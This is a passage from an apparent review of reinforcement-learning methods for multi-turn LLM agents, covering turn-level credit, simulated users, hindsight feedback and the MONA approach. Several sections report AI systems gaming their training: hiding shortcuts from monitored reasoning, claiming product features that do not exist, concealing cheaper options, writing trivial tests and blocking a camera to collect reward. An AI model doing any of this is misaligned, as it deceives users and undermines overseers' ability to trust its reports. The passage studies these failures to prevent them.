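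Comparisons based on single runs suggest which parts of the method matter. On WebShop, the full method reached 89.1%. Rewarding each token separately gave 82.0%, adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing a single advantage gave 81.3%, and using outcome rewards alone gave 76.6%. On VisualSokoban, the puzzle's own step penalties helped less than the learned rewards (87.5% against 93.0%).

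Liu and colleagues also trained an agent on SOTOPIA with multi-turn DPO alone. Plain GRPO did substantially better, whether DPO used fresh attempts or a fixed dataset. Comparisons of whole attempts seem more useful here as a source of step rewards than as a direct training loss for the agent.

### Credit from a critic

A critic offers another way to separate the steps, because the change in its estimate V from one turn to the next shows whether the turn helped. Leaving out discounting, the standard formula is

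δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

where λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later surprises affect the credit for a turn. Take a failed workshop with three turns. The critic starts at 0.5, rises to 0.7 after the agent books a good room, and falls to 0.3 after it picks dull speakers. The event then fails.

| Turn | λ = 0 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the room | +0.20 | −0.31 | −0.50 |
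| Choose the speakers | −0.40 | −0.64 | −0.70 |
| Run the event | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

With λ = 0, the good booking receives positive credit even though the attempt failed, but the credit is only as accurate as the critic. With λ = 1, the credit is the final result minus the critic's value estimate before the turn. Errors in the critic then cause no systematic bias, but every turn of a failed attempt receives negative credit, including the good ones.

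In CAPO, the critic makes one estimate per turn, and all tokens of the turn share one advantage. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, Wang and colleagues report these success rates, averaged over three runs:

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.0 | 76.4 | 72.4 |
| GRPO | 44.2 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| GiGPO | 50.0 | 88.6 | 79.1 |
| CAPO | 58.2 | 92.9 | 86.6 |

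The new credit assignment explains only part of CAPO's gain over PPO, because CAPO also changes how far each update may move the probability of a whole turn. With the new credit assignment but PPO's usual updates, the agent scored 84.3 on familiar ALFWorld tasks, so about half of the 16-point gain comes from the update rule. The main experiments also used λ = 1, the setting that still penalises good turns in failed attempts.

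Counting in turns helps because discounting per token leaves early decisions with almost no credit. A discount factor of 0.95 per turn leaves 77% of a reward after five turns, but the same factor per token leaves a few millionths after 240 tokens, roughly the length of a WebShop attempt. In a separate comparison, lowering the discount factor from 1 to 0.95 reduced the average WebShop score from 73.7 to 63.0 with token-level credit, but only from 74.8 to 73.5 with turn-level credit.

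*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses λ = 0.8 between turns, then lets each token's credit vary around its turn's average. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 48.1% correctly after this training, compared with 39.3% after GRPO and 40.9% after PPO. When every token in a turn received the same credit, the score dropped to 41.8%. Most of the gain on this benchmark therefore depends on varying credit within turns, whereas token-level rewards hurt iStar. Each setting had one training run, so the disagreement may not mean much.

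Scores from different papers are hard to compare. On WebShop, GRPO reaches 80.1% in the iStar experiments and 44.2% in the CAPO experiments, which use different models and training settings. A new method's lead over GRPO depends heavily on how well its designers tuned GRPO.

When the desired end state is known, a program can measure progress without a critic. In *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), agents handle customer requests by changing a database. The reward for each step is the reduction in the number of rows that differ from the target database, divided by the number that differed at the start. If the workshop needs four new entries, a correct booking earns 0.25 and a wrong one loses 0.25. Apart from a penalty for actions that break the rules, these rewards add up to the total progress made, so the agent cannot collect extra reward by repeatedly booking and cancelling a room.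 It could do so if every confirmed room earned a fixed reward.

The trained 32-billion-parameter model succeeded on 79.5% of tasks in τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, compared with 40.7% for the base model. That increase includes supervised training on successful examples, so it does not show the effect of step rewards alone. The method also requires a target state, which exists for bookings and refunds but not for the mood of the attendees.

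### Weak starting models and dense teacher feedback

Groups in which every attempt fails are most common when a weak model faces long tasks. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, using models they trained from scratch so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. The tasks are synthetic crafting puzzles in which the agent combines materials over several steps to make a target item. Short tasks take up to 5 steps, middle tasks 6 to 8, and long tasks 9 or more.

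One model learned only from good demonstrations, another from good and poor ones in equal numbers, and a third from twice as many poor ones as good. Each then trained further on long tasks, either with GRPO and a reward for success or with feedback from an ideal teacher. The teacher is a model that already plans well. At each token of the student's own attempt, training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Average success across short, middle and long tasks was:

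| Starting model | Before | After GRPO | After teacher feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good demonstrations only | 79.3 | 79.2 | 78.2 |
| Equal numbers | 26.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
| Mostly poor demonstrations | 15.2 | 13.6 | 33.8 |

The figures support the claim that outcome training stalls on long tasks from a weak start. Before this training, the weakest model had completed no long tasks, even with eight attempts at each. Its score on them was still zero after GRPO training on long tasks, and the researchers found that the updates had vanished in the early stages. But GRPO worked well from the middle starting point. GRPO also improved the weakest model from 15.2 to 22.6 when the training tasks were short, which fits the earlier theoretical result about gradually lengthening tasks.

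The benefit of dense feedback is also less specific to long tasks than the averages suggest. After teacher feedback, the weakest model still completed only 5.3% of long tasks, and most of its improvement came on shorter ones. Teacher feedback on short tasks raised its average to 33.6, almost the same as with feedback on long tasks. A teacher's probabilities also give the student much more information than step rewards, because they show what to do next instead of only grading what the student did.

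Teacher feedback also has drawbacks. The student copied the teacher's habits and its attempts became less varied, so from the middle starting point it solved 46.4% of tasks in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 54.7% with GRPO. When the teacher knew different recipes for the same items, the student's performance on familiar tasks collapsed. The method offers little to an agent that is already better than any available teacher.

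### The cost of scoring written reasoning

Step-reward models for mathematics score the reasoning a model writes. In agent tasks, developers also read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Scoring it can make it unreliable evidence of what the agent is doing, because the agent can raise its score by changing what it writes without changing what it does.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

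The finding is a stronger objection to some step rewards than to others. An agent can avoid a penalty on the wording of its reasoning by rewording it, but LOGIGEN's reward depends only on the database, so the agent has to change the database to earn it. iStar and CAPO fall in between. Their rewards come from outcomes, not from a judge of whether the reasoning sounds acceptable, but both methods train a turn's reasoning and action together as one unit. It is an open question whether this joint training also makes reasoning less informative over long training runs.

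### Where agents stand

Most of the experiments above use models with at most 8 billion parameters and tasks of at most 50 turns. Leading commercial agents can do much more. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

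Such progress shows that current training methods can produce agents for long tasks, but the laboratories disclose too little to show which kind of feedback is responsible. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic (December 2026) attributes most of the recent capability growth to better algorithms and says that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations. These statements do not separate the effects of preference comparisons from those of outcome rewards or step rewards. Google says it avoids penalising written reasoning, but that leaves many possible ways of assigning credit to the steps of a task.

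## Judging a reply by the conversation that follows it

What happens after a reply depends largely on the user. A reply can please the user at once but lead to a bad decision, and a tiresome clarifying question can prevent an hour of corrections. Some researchers therefore keep the usual training update, which makes a single reply more or less likely, but base it on a judgement of what follows the reply. The reply's score is then a Q-value whose reward covers the rest of the conversation or its consequences.

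Suppose a user planning a workshop asks whether a cheap hall has a projector. The listing doesn't mention one, and 40% of such halls have one. The assistant could confidently say yes (reply A), or say that the listing doesn't mention one and suggest calling first (reply B). The user would rate the help 5 if the hall has a projector, 1 if they discover on the day that it doesn't, and 4 if they find that out by phone in time to book elsewhere.

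| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| User's belief that there is a projector | 95% | 40% |
| Rating now, based on that belief | 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 1 = 4.8 | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.4 |
| Average rating after the event | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.4 |

Reply A gets the higher rating at first only because it makes the user too optimistic. If we use these ratings as rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater prefers A 60% of the time before the event and B 86% of the time afterwards. A DPO update uses the same two replies to the same prompt in both cases, so Z(s) still cancels and only the "chosen" and "rejected" labels swap.

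### Comparing whole conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, collected verdicts on pairs of complete conversations with the same starting prompt. They argue that a rater cannot tell whether a chatbot should answer directly or ask for details without seeing how the user reacts and what the chatbot does next. Their method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), also drops the assumption of a hidden reward. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, after accounting for the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy. The value of reply y in conversation x is

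Q(x, y) = average chance that the finished conversation beats a rival one − α · (remaining penalties)

and each round of training adjusts the probability of every reply separately:

π_new(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x)^(αη) · π_old(y|x)^(1−αη) · exp( η Q(x, y) )

where α sets the price of the penalty and η the size of the update. The current policy produces the rival conversation from the very beginning, so a reply competes with every route the conversation could have taken. Shani and colleagues prove that, with exact Q-values, the policy's distance from the ideal one shrinks at least in proportion to 1/t after t rounds.

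In their main experiment, a teacher model explains a topic to a student model without knowing how the student likes to learn. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, wrote the example conversations and supplied the verdicts. The teacher and student were small T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters. The researchers also trained teachers on verdicts about single replies, in two ways. One judge saw two replies and had to estimate their effect on the conversation. The other saw how the conversation ended after each reply. Each row below gives the percentage of comparisons that a method won, according to a smaller judge model:

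| Training | Against imitation only | Against single replies, effect estimated | Against single replies, endings shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies, effect estimated | 83.6 | – | 51.5 |
| Single replies, endings shown | 80.3 | 48.5 | – |
| Whole conversations, learned reward | 78.8 | 60.1 | 59.2 |
| Whole conversations, MTPO (best version) | 90.7 | 64.6 | 63.4 |

Judging whole conversations worked better than judging single replies when the two were compared directly. For single replies, showing the judge how each conversation ended was no better than asking it to estimate the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation. Shani and colleagues suggest that the endings become outdated as training changes the policy that produced them. Two replies at the same turn also share a history, so comparing them cannot reveal that the conversation had already gone wrong.

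No humans rated these conversations. The judge's instructions also listed qualities of a good lesson "other than whether the student was able to understand", such as clarity and encouraging questions. A judgement can therefore cover a whole conversation and still leave out the benefit to the student. In a second experiment, the model sold cars and its reward was the sale price, so the customer's interests did not count. MTPO reached an average of 57.1 there using only comparisons, close to the 58.4 from training on the price itself.

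### Simulating the next few turns

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by simulating the turns after it. GPT-4o-mini plays a user who knows the goal, such as a finished article, but has instructions to make vague requests and occasional mistakes. The score is the average over three simulated continuations of up to two turns, each worth

R = task success + interactivity − min( λ · tokens, 1 )

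Task success can mean similarity to the target article or a correct answer. A judge model rates interactivity from 0 to 1. With the λ that Wu and colleagues chose for documents, 2,000 tokens lower the score by 0.2. They rank several replies to the same history by score and turn them into DPO pairs.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The first reply gives code that also removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The second asks which options the user wants. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the first reply. If only task success counts, both replies score zero, because the first gives the wrong code and the second doesn't yet give any. When the score includes two or three simulated turns after the reply, the question scores much higher because it leads to correct code.

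Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. The best DPO version raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 12.5% to 16.5%, the share of programs that passed their tests from 11.0% to 13.0%, and document similarity from 35.0 to 36.8. The paper reports an average improvement of 18.5% in task performance, but this is a relative gain on low starting scores. Interactivity on documents rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100, as expected, since the reward includes it.

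Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write a document with one of the assistants over at least eight turns. The researchers report that satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the untuned one, and that people spent 10.4% less time. Between turns 6 and 9, ratings of the untuned model fell while ratings of the trained model rose. Some participants complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given. Participants rated the assistants only during and straight after the conversation, so the study doesn't show whether the documents were useful later.

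### Asking for feedback after the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues delay the rating until the user has acted. Their main setting is an online shop, where a chatbot knows the features and prices of three products. A customer, played by Llama-3.1-70B, needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer talks to the chatbots of two shops, decides what to buy in each, and says which service was better. With hindsight feedback, the customer learns whether the purchase meets the requirement before rating the services.

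The researchers measure the real benefit separately. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the dearer one scores 0.77. Training Llama-2-7B as the chatbot gave these results:

| Training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Real benefit |
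|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight feedback | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight feedback | 0.41 | 0.18 |

An average benefit of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought a product without the feature they needed. The chatbot had learned to claim features the products did not have.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes need not be very accurate. The simulator produces them without access to the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot cannot improve its rating by making false ones. When the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, the benefit after PPO was still 0.12. These outcomes were easy to simulate, though, because the product table already determines whether a television has 8K resolution.

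They also tested the approach with 200 people, using Llama-3-8B chatbots trained with DPO:

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | Real benefit | Regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, while their later ratings differed by more than a point. But the participants were assigned a requirement, read prewritten replies and bought nothing. The exercise took about five minutes, and the only consequence was a message on the screen.

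### Whether simulated users behave like people

Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with people in ten shopping scenarios, with 30 people judging each. The model chose the same shop as the majority every time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, because a model that matches the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 20 tries.

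Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether the choice of simulator matters. They trained several copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a model instructed to role-play a user, as in CollabLLM. Another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages to chatbots. Then 283 people wrote documents with pairs of assistants, following CollabLLM's study protocol, and chose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%.

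This shows that higher scores from a role-playing simulator may not reflect any benefit to real users. The first assistant scored 88.5 out of 100 with the simulator it had trained with and 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. Using a larger model as the simulator produced a significantly better assistant only when the simulator was fine-tuned. These findings don't refute the CollabLLM result, because Suh and colleagues used a different base model and reward, and their participants compared replies side by side.

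Role-playing models are often too cooperative. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared them with real customers in 2,790 sales conversations at a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. At selected points, a model wrote the customer's next message from the real conversation so far, and a second model classified the real and simulated messages. The simulator closely matched customers who went on to pay. Among those who did not, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers seemed to be considering the purchase 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones. An assistant trained on such simulations would learn that pressure works better than it does. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest reduced the average error, but mostly by making simulated buyers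 too reluctant.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 user simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. It reports that the simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback and that more capable models were not reliably more realistic. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. The simulated users were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

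### How many turns ahead to simulate

A longer simulation leaves out less of the future. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees N steps of consequences, the steps after that can change the difference between two options by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 7.3 for 2 steps, 1.1 for 20 and 0.05 for 50, on a scale where the highest possible total is 10.

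The theorem assumes that the rater sees what really happens, but errors in a simulated conversation accumulate. A simulated user who is 90% reliable at each turn gets through 20 turns without an error only 12% of the time. Suh and colleagues observed a related effect in training. When they tested assistants with the more realistic simulator, those trained with a role-playing user fell further behind as the conversation went on.

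Wu and colleagues tried windows of one, two and three turns. Longer windows generally worked better, and they settled on two to limit computation. Their training conversations averaged about five turns, so we can infer little from this about advice whose effects appear after a month. Suh and colleagues suggest limiting the errors by starting short simulations from points in real conversations.

### Later satisfaction and real benefit

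Even an accurate later rating can miss harm that the user never discovers. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them, but A costs $950 and B costs $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight feedback mentions only Option A. The customer buys it, finds that it meets the requirement and has no reason to complain, despite overpaying by $180. The researchers acknowledge that their hindsight feedback may still encourage this kind of concealment, because the customer learns nothing about the other products.

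Few studies have followed real users for long enough to check simulated judgements. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation, then to rate it again when a related email arrives. Over two weeks, eight people gave 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 fell. One participant had relied on ChatGPT to tell colleagues confidently about a workplace policy, then learned that it had been repealed. The overall fall in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045), and trust was one of five dimensions tested, so the result is only suggestive. A related email also doesn't prove that the user acted on the advice.

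Early enthusiasm can also fade even when nothing goes wrong. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people were more willing to recommend a goal-setting chatbot than a control activity, but the gap shrank from 0.86 standard deviations at first to 0.32 two weeks later.

Other effects take longer to appear or occur outside the conversation. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites Ehsan and colleagues' year-long study of cancer specialists, in which immediate performance gains could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgement. A specialist might be satisfied throughout. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week randomised study that assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral assistant, or to none, and found the effect stated in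 the title. A user's rating of the assistant would not reveal that kind of harm.

The conversation can also change the standard by which the user later judges it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found in experiments that people who shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. If training rewards high ratings a month later, a model could earn them by giving good advice or by making users more dependent on it. This incentive to influence the outcome is one reason to consider rewarding replies that an overseer approves without using observed outcomes.

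## Training one step at a time on far-sighted approval

If training rewards an agent for how a task turns out, the agent can sometimes get more reward by influencing the measurement than by doing the task well. Suppose attendees rate the workshop on a feedback form that the agent writes at step 5. The agent asks only about the lunch, then spends the rest of the budget on an excellent one at step 15, so the workshop gets a high score even though the talks are dull.

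In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this multi-step reward hacking. The high reward depended on at least two of the steps together. A form that asks about lunch scores badly if the lunch is poor, and a good lunch does little to raise the score on a form that asks about the talks. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake because users rate agreement highly. Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step reward hacking to be much harder to detect, partly because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones. They therefore propose deliberately training one step at a time.

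### The one-step objective

In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + average of V(next state)

where V is the expected sum of all later rewards. Long-range planning comes from V, and so does the incentive to write a form about lunch, because V carries the final score back to step 5. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) drops V and maximises

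rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, which is often zero in the middle of a task. The approval, rᴬ, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to book a room before inviting speakers, as long as the overseer understands why that helps.

Approval does not prevent hacking if training also credits each step with later rewards. Suppose the overseer rates the lunch-only form 0.4 and a broader form 0.7, while the final scores would be 0.95 and 0.60. An agent that maximises the sum of approval and final score gets 1.35 with the lunch-only form and 1.30 with the broader one, so it still games the form. Training with step-reward models usually maximises such a sum. Under MONA, only the approval ratings count at step 5, so the agent chooses the broader form.

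The approval also must not depend on what happens after the action. The overseer may think for a week or commission a research project, but may not wait to see the outcome. This excludes rollout labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*, which come from finishing the task and checking the result.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the resulting incentives. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if controlling it directly could raise the agent's objective. In ordinary training, the action at step 5 affects the next state and, through it, every later state and reward. All those rewards count towards the objective, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the state its action produces, the immediate reward and the approval. They prove this by tracing arrows in a diagram of what affects what. MONA still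 leaves the agent with a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step. The theorem also describes the training objective, so it does not guarantee that a trained model will never plan a hack.

The experiments use numerical scores, but approval can also come from human preferences. An overseer could compare two possible next actions, and one-step DPO could train on the preference. Z(s) would cancel exactly because both actions start from the same state, and the overseer would judge each step separately. The results would depend on how well the overseer could foresee each action's consequences.

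Farquhar and colleagues prove that a one-step agent acts optimally if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, and does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the value under the expert's policy. In the earlier example, the two programmes yield 1 and 0 in the large hall, and 2/3 and 1/2 in the small room. An overseer who would take the hall and always pick the worse programme gets 0. This overseer's approval is 0 for the hall and 1/2 for the small room, so the agent takes the small room, picks the better programme and gets 2/3. The agent does better than the overseer but misses the best plan, which yields 1, because the overseer's approval assumes that the worse programme would be picked in the hall.

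### Writing tests, then code

The main experiment with a language model used short programming problems and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. Each attempt had two steps:

1. The agent writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. A separate copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover.
2. The agent writes the code. The reward is the share of its own tests that the code passes, minus a small penalty for length.

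This setup represents tasks where the developer cannot check the result directly and relies on the agent for part of the evaluation. The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, because it otherwise solved the problems too well for training to improve it. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also affected how the model was trained to write tests.

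After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the list unchanged. Because of the length penalty, this earned 0.016 more reward than calling the sorting function. Later it settled on code that returned a constant. Averaged over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured reward, but MONA's code did better on tests that the agent had not written.

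The weights help explain the result, because the test score counts for a tenth as much as the code score. If repeating one test halved the test score, the agent would lose 0.05, but passing all ten tests instead of eight would gain it 0.2. Under MONA, that gain has no effect on how the agent writes tests.

The theorem implies that the MONA agent gains no later benefit from writing weak tests, but the agent may still write them. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of the co-authors, Filan (2025) pointed out that a trivial test can be correct and so earn full marks. Lindner answered that the model has no initial tendency to write trivial tests, and that the scoring model probably favours thorough ones even though it is asked to check correctness. The scoring instructions do describe the result as the "overall quality and effectiveness" of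 the tests. The team did not try a scorer that judged correctness alone. MONA removed the incentive to write weak tests, but a slight preference for thorough tests in the scorer may have been needed to keep the tests good. Lindner considers such a preference realistic, because a human rater would also find ten identical tests odd.

### The camera gridworld

The researchers varied the horizon and the quality of the approval in a small simulated world, a 4-by-4 grid where an agent can push two boxes towards a hole. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01, with a limit of 50 steps. A camera pointed at the hole ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. The designer wants one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. The second box always raises the agent's score, since even using all 50 steps subtracts only 0.50.

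The researchers calculated the best policy for a corrected reward, which subtracts a point for the second box, and used that policy's value function as the approval. They then varied the optimisation horizon M, the number of steps of real reward that training considers. M = 1 is MONA and M = 50 is ordinary reinforcement learning. With accurate approval, the one-step agent behaved as intended, and camera-blocking became more common as M grew.

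Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval to imitate a poor overseer. The one-step agent then behaved as intended less consistently and needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon still gave good performance without hacking. In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could safely be. A developer who does not know what the hack is cannot find the safe range this way, so Farquhar and colleagues advise estimating it conservatively.

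Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on the task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from the released data. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of attempts and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while with MONA the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. These figures confirm the published contrast, but they come from the original training runs, not an independent one. In a further test, Farquhar and colleagues applied MONA to a policy that always blocked the camera, and training removed the habit, so MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

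Heath also replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, two small classifiers that predict intended behaviour and hacking. The best calibrated version produced no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly did one run per setting. An agent that rarely accomplishes anything has few chances to hack, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

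### Approval that depends on outcomes

In a third experiment, on loan applications, MONA also prevented the hacking that ordinary training produced. But hacking returned when the approval came from having a frozen model finish the task and scoring the result. The agent had no incentive to set up its own later steps, but it could still learn which actions led the frozen model to a high score.

Farquhar and colleagues list ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

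| How the overseer rates a step | Weak point |
|---|---|
| Predicts how much it would help if the overseer finished the task | Allows only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how much it would help if the agent finished the task | Allows only plans that the overseer can follow |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from a hack |
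| Finishes the task, perhaps in a simulator, and uses the score | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | Identical to ordinary training |

They expect that predicting how the agent would continue will often be the right choice, and their main experiments use it.

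They also object to feedback after simulated consequences, as in *RLHS*, because it can reward hacks that take several steps. But foresight can miss single-step mistakes that hindsight would expose. For example, an overseer who knows no more than the user would approve of the assistant that confidently promises a projector. Farquhar and colleagues would leave such problems to other methods, such as scalable oversight, which helps people judge work they could not judge unaided.

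The overseer's approval can also depend on outcomes they imagine. Filan raised an argument from a 2020 post by Richard Ngo, in which an AI writes the opening of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book selling well and approves, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. One-step training then rewards the start of a long-term deception. Lindner accepted that such a policy could score best under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it, since each small change towards it would also have to look good to the overseer.

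Filan argues that the danger comes from partial foresight, when an overseer can predict a plan's result but doesn't understand how the plan achieves it. Suppose the agent proposes hiring a promoter who always fills the hall by sending false invitations. An overseer who knows nothing about the promoter has no reason to approve, and one who knows about the invitations will refuse, but one who knows only that the hall will be full will approve. Lindner thought this combination of good prediction and poor understanding was uncommon, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it. It also seems likely whenever an agent delegates work to a company or program whose results are easier to predict than its methods.

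### Approval-directed agents

The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, three years before the work on comparing clips of robots. In his essay, available on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each action after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both of them, so whichever of them is weaker limits the quality of the decisions. Christiano argues that this limit is worth accepting mainly because mistakes do less damage. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur becomes careless too, whereas an agent pursuing a wrongly specified goal has a reason to hide the problem.

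Christiano allowed Hugh to use hindsight, which MONA excludes. Arthur also deliberately predicts ratings when choosing an action, while MONA only specifies how training rewards actions. Christiano thought the most important open question was whether anyone could build an intelligent agent of this kind without it developing its own internal goals. MONA leaves this open as well. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model with a "character" from other parts of its training might pursue hacks that MONA never rewarded.

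One of Christiano's examples shows a problem with using comparisons as approval. Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Comparisons from an overseer who knows the answer would have the same effect, because 99% of the verdicts would favour crossing. Christiano suggests having Hugh judge the risk as Arthur sees it, or rate a disastrous crossing far lower than an unnecessary detour, though a bare preference cannot express the size of that difference.

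### What the method gives up

MONA does not address hacking within a single step. In the programming experiment, an agent could write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer, and the researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage this. They argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to find and fix than multi-step hacks, if the steps are short enough. A step should be short enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and too short for the agent to do unacceptable harm. For a research agent, Lindner suggests judging the approach after an hour instead of the result after a day.

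A short horizon does not strictly guarantee protection, even against hacks that normally take several steps. An agent may stumble into a situation where such a hack is only one step away, for example if a box happens to end up in front of the camera.

The method also excludes good strategies that no overseer would foresee. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have learned "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Filan, who follows computer Go, is less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Judging a move is easier than inventing one, so a panel of experts with time to debate might have approved it. Filan suggests training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement and measuring how far it surpasses that amateur, which would give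 the first real estimate of how much the method limits performance.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of that time. They considered agents too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to justify the loss of performance, and advised better monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable. Agents can now match professionals on a large share of paid freelance projects, so developers would need to reconsider this assessment.

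Evidence that MONA works on long tasks is still limited. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, says that related methods have not been tested in frontier systems, with MONA a notable exception. But the tests on language models had only two steps. Lindner told Filan that the team had wanted more realistic demonstrations, but the agents available when the project began explored too poorly for training to work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists MONA among the remedies for deceptive agents, but the listing is not new evidence that it works on long tasks.

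### What scaling should mean

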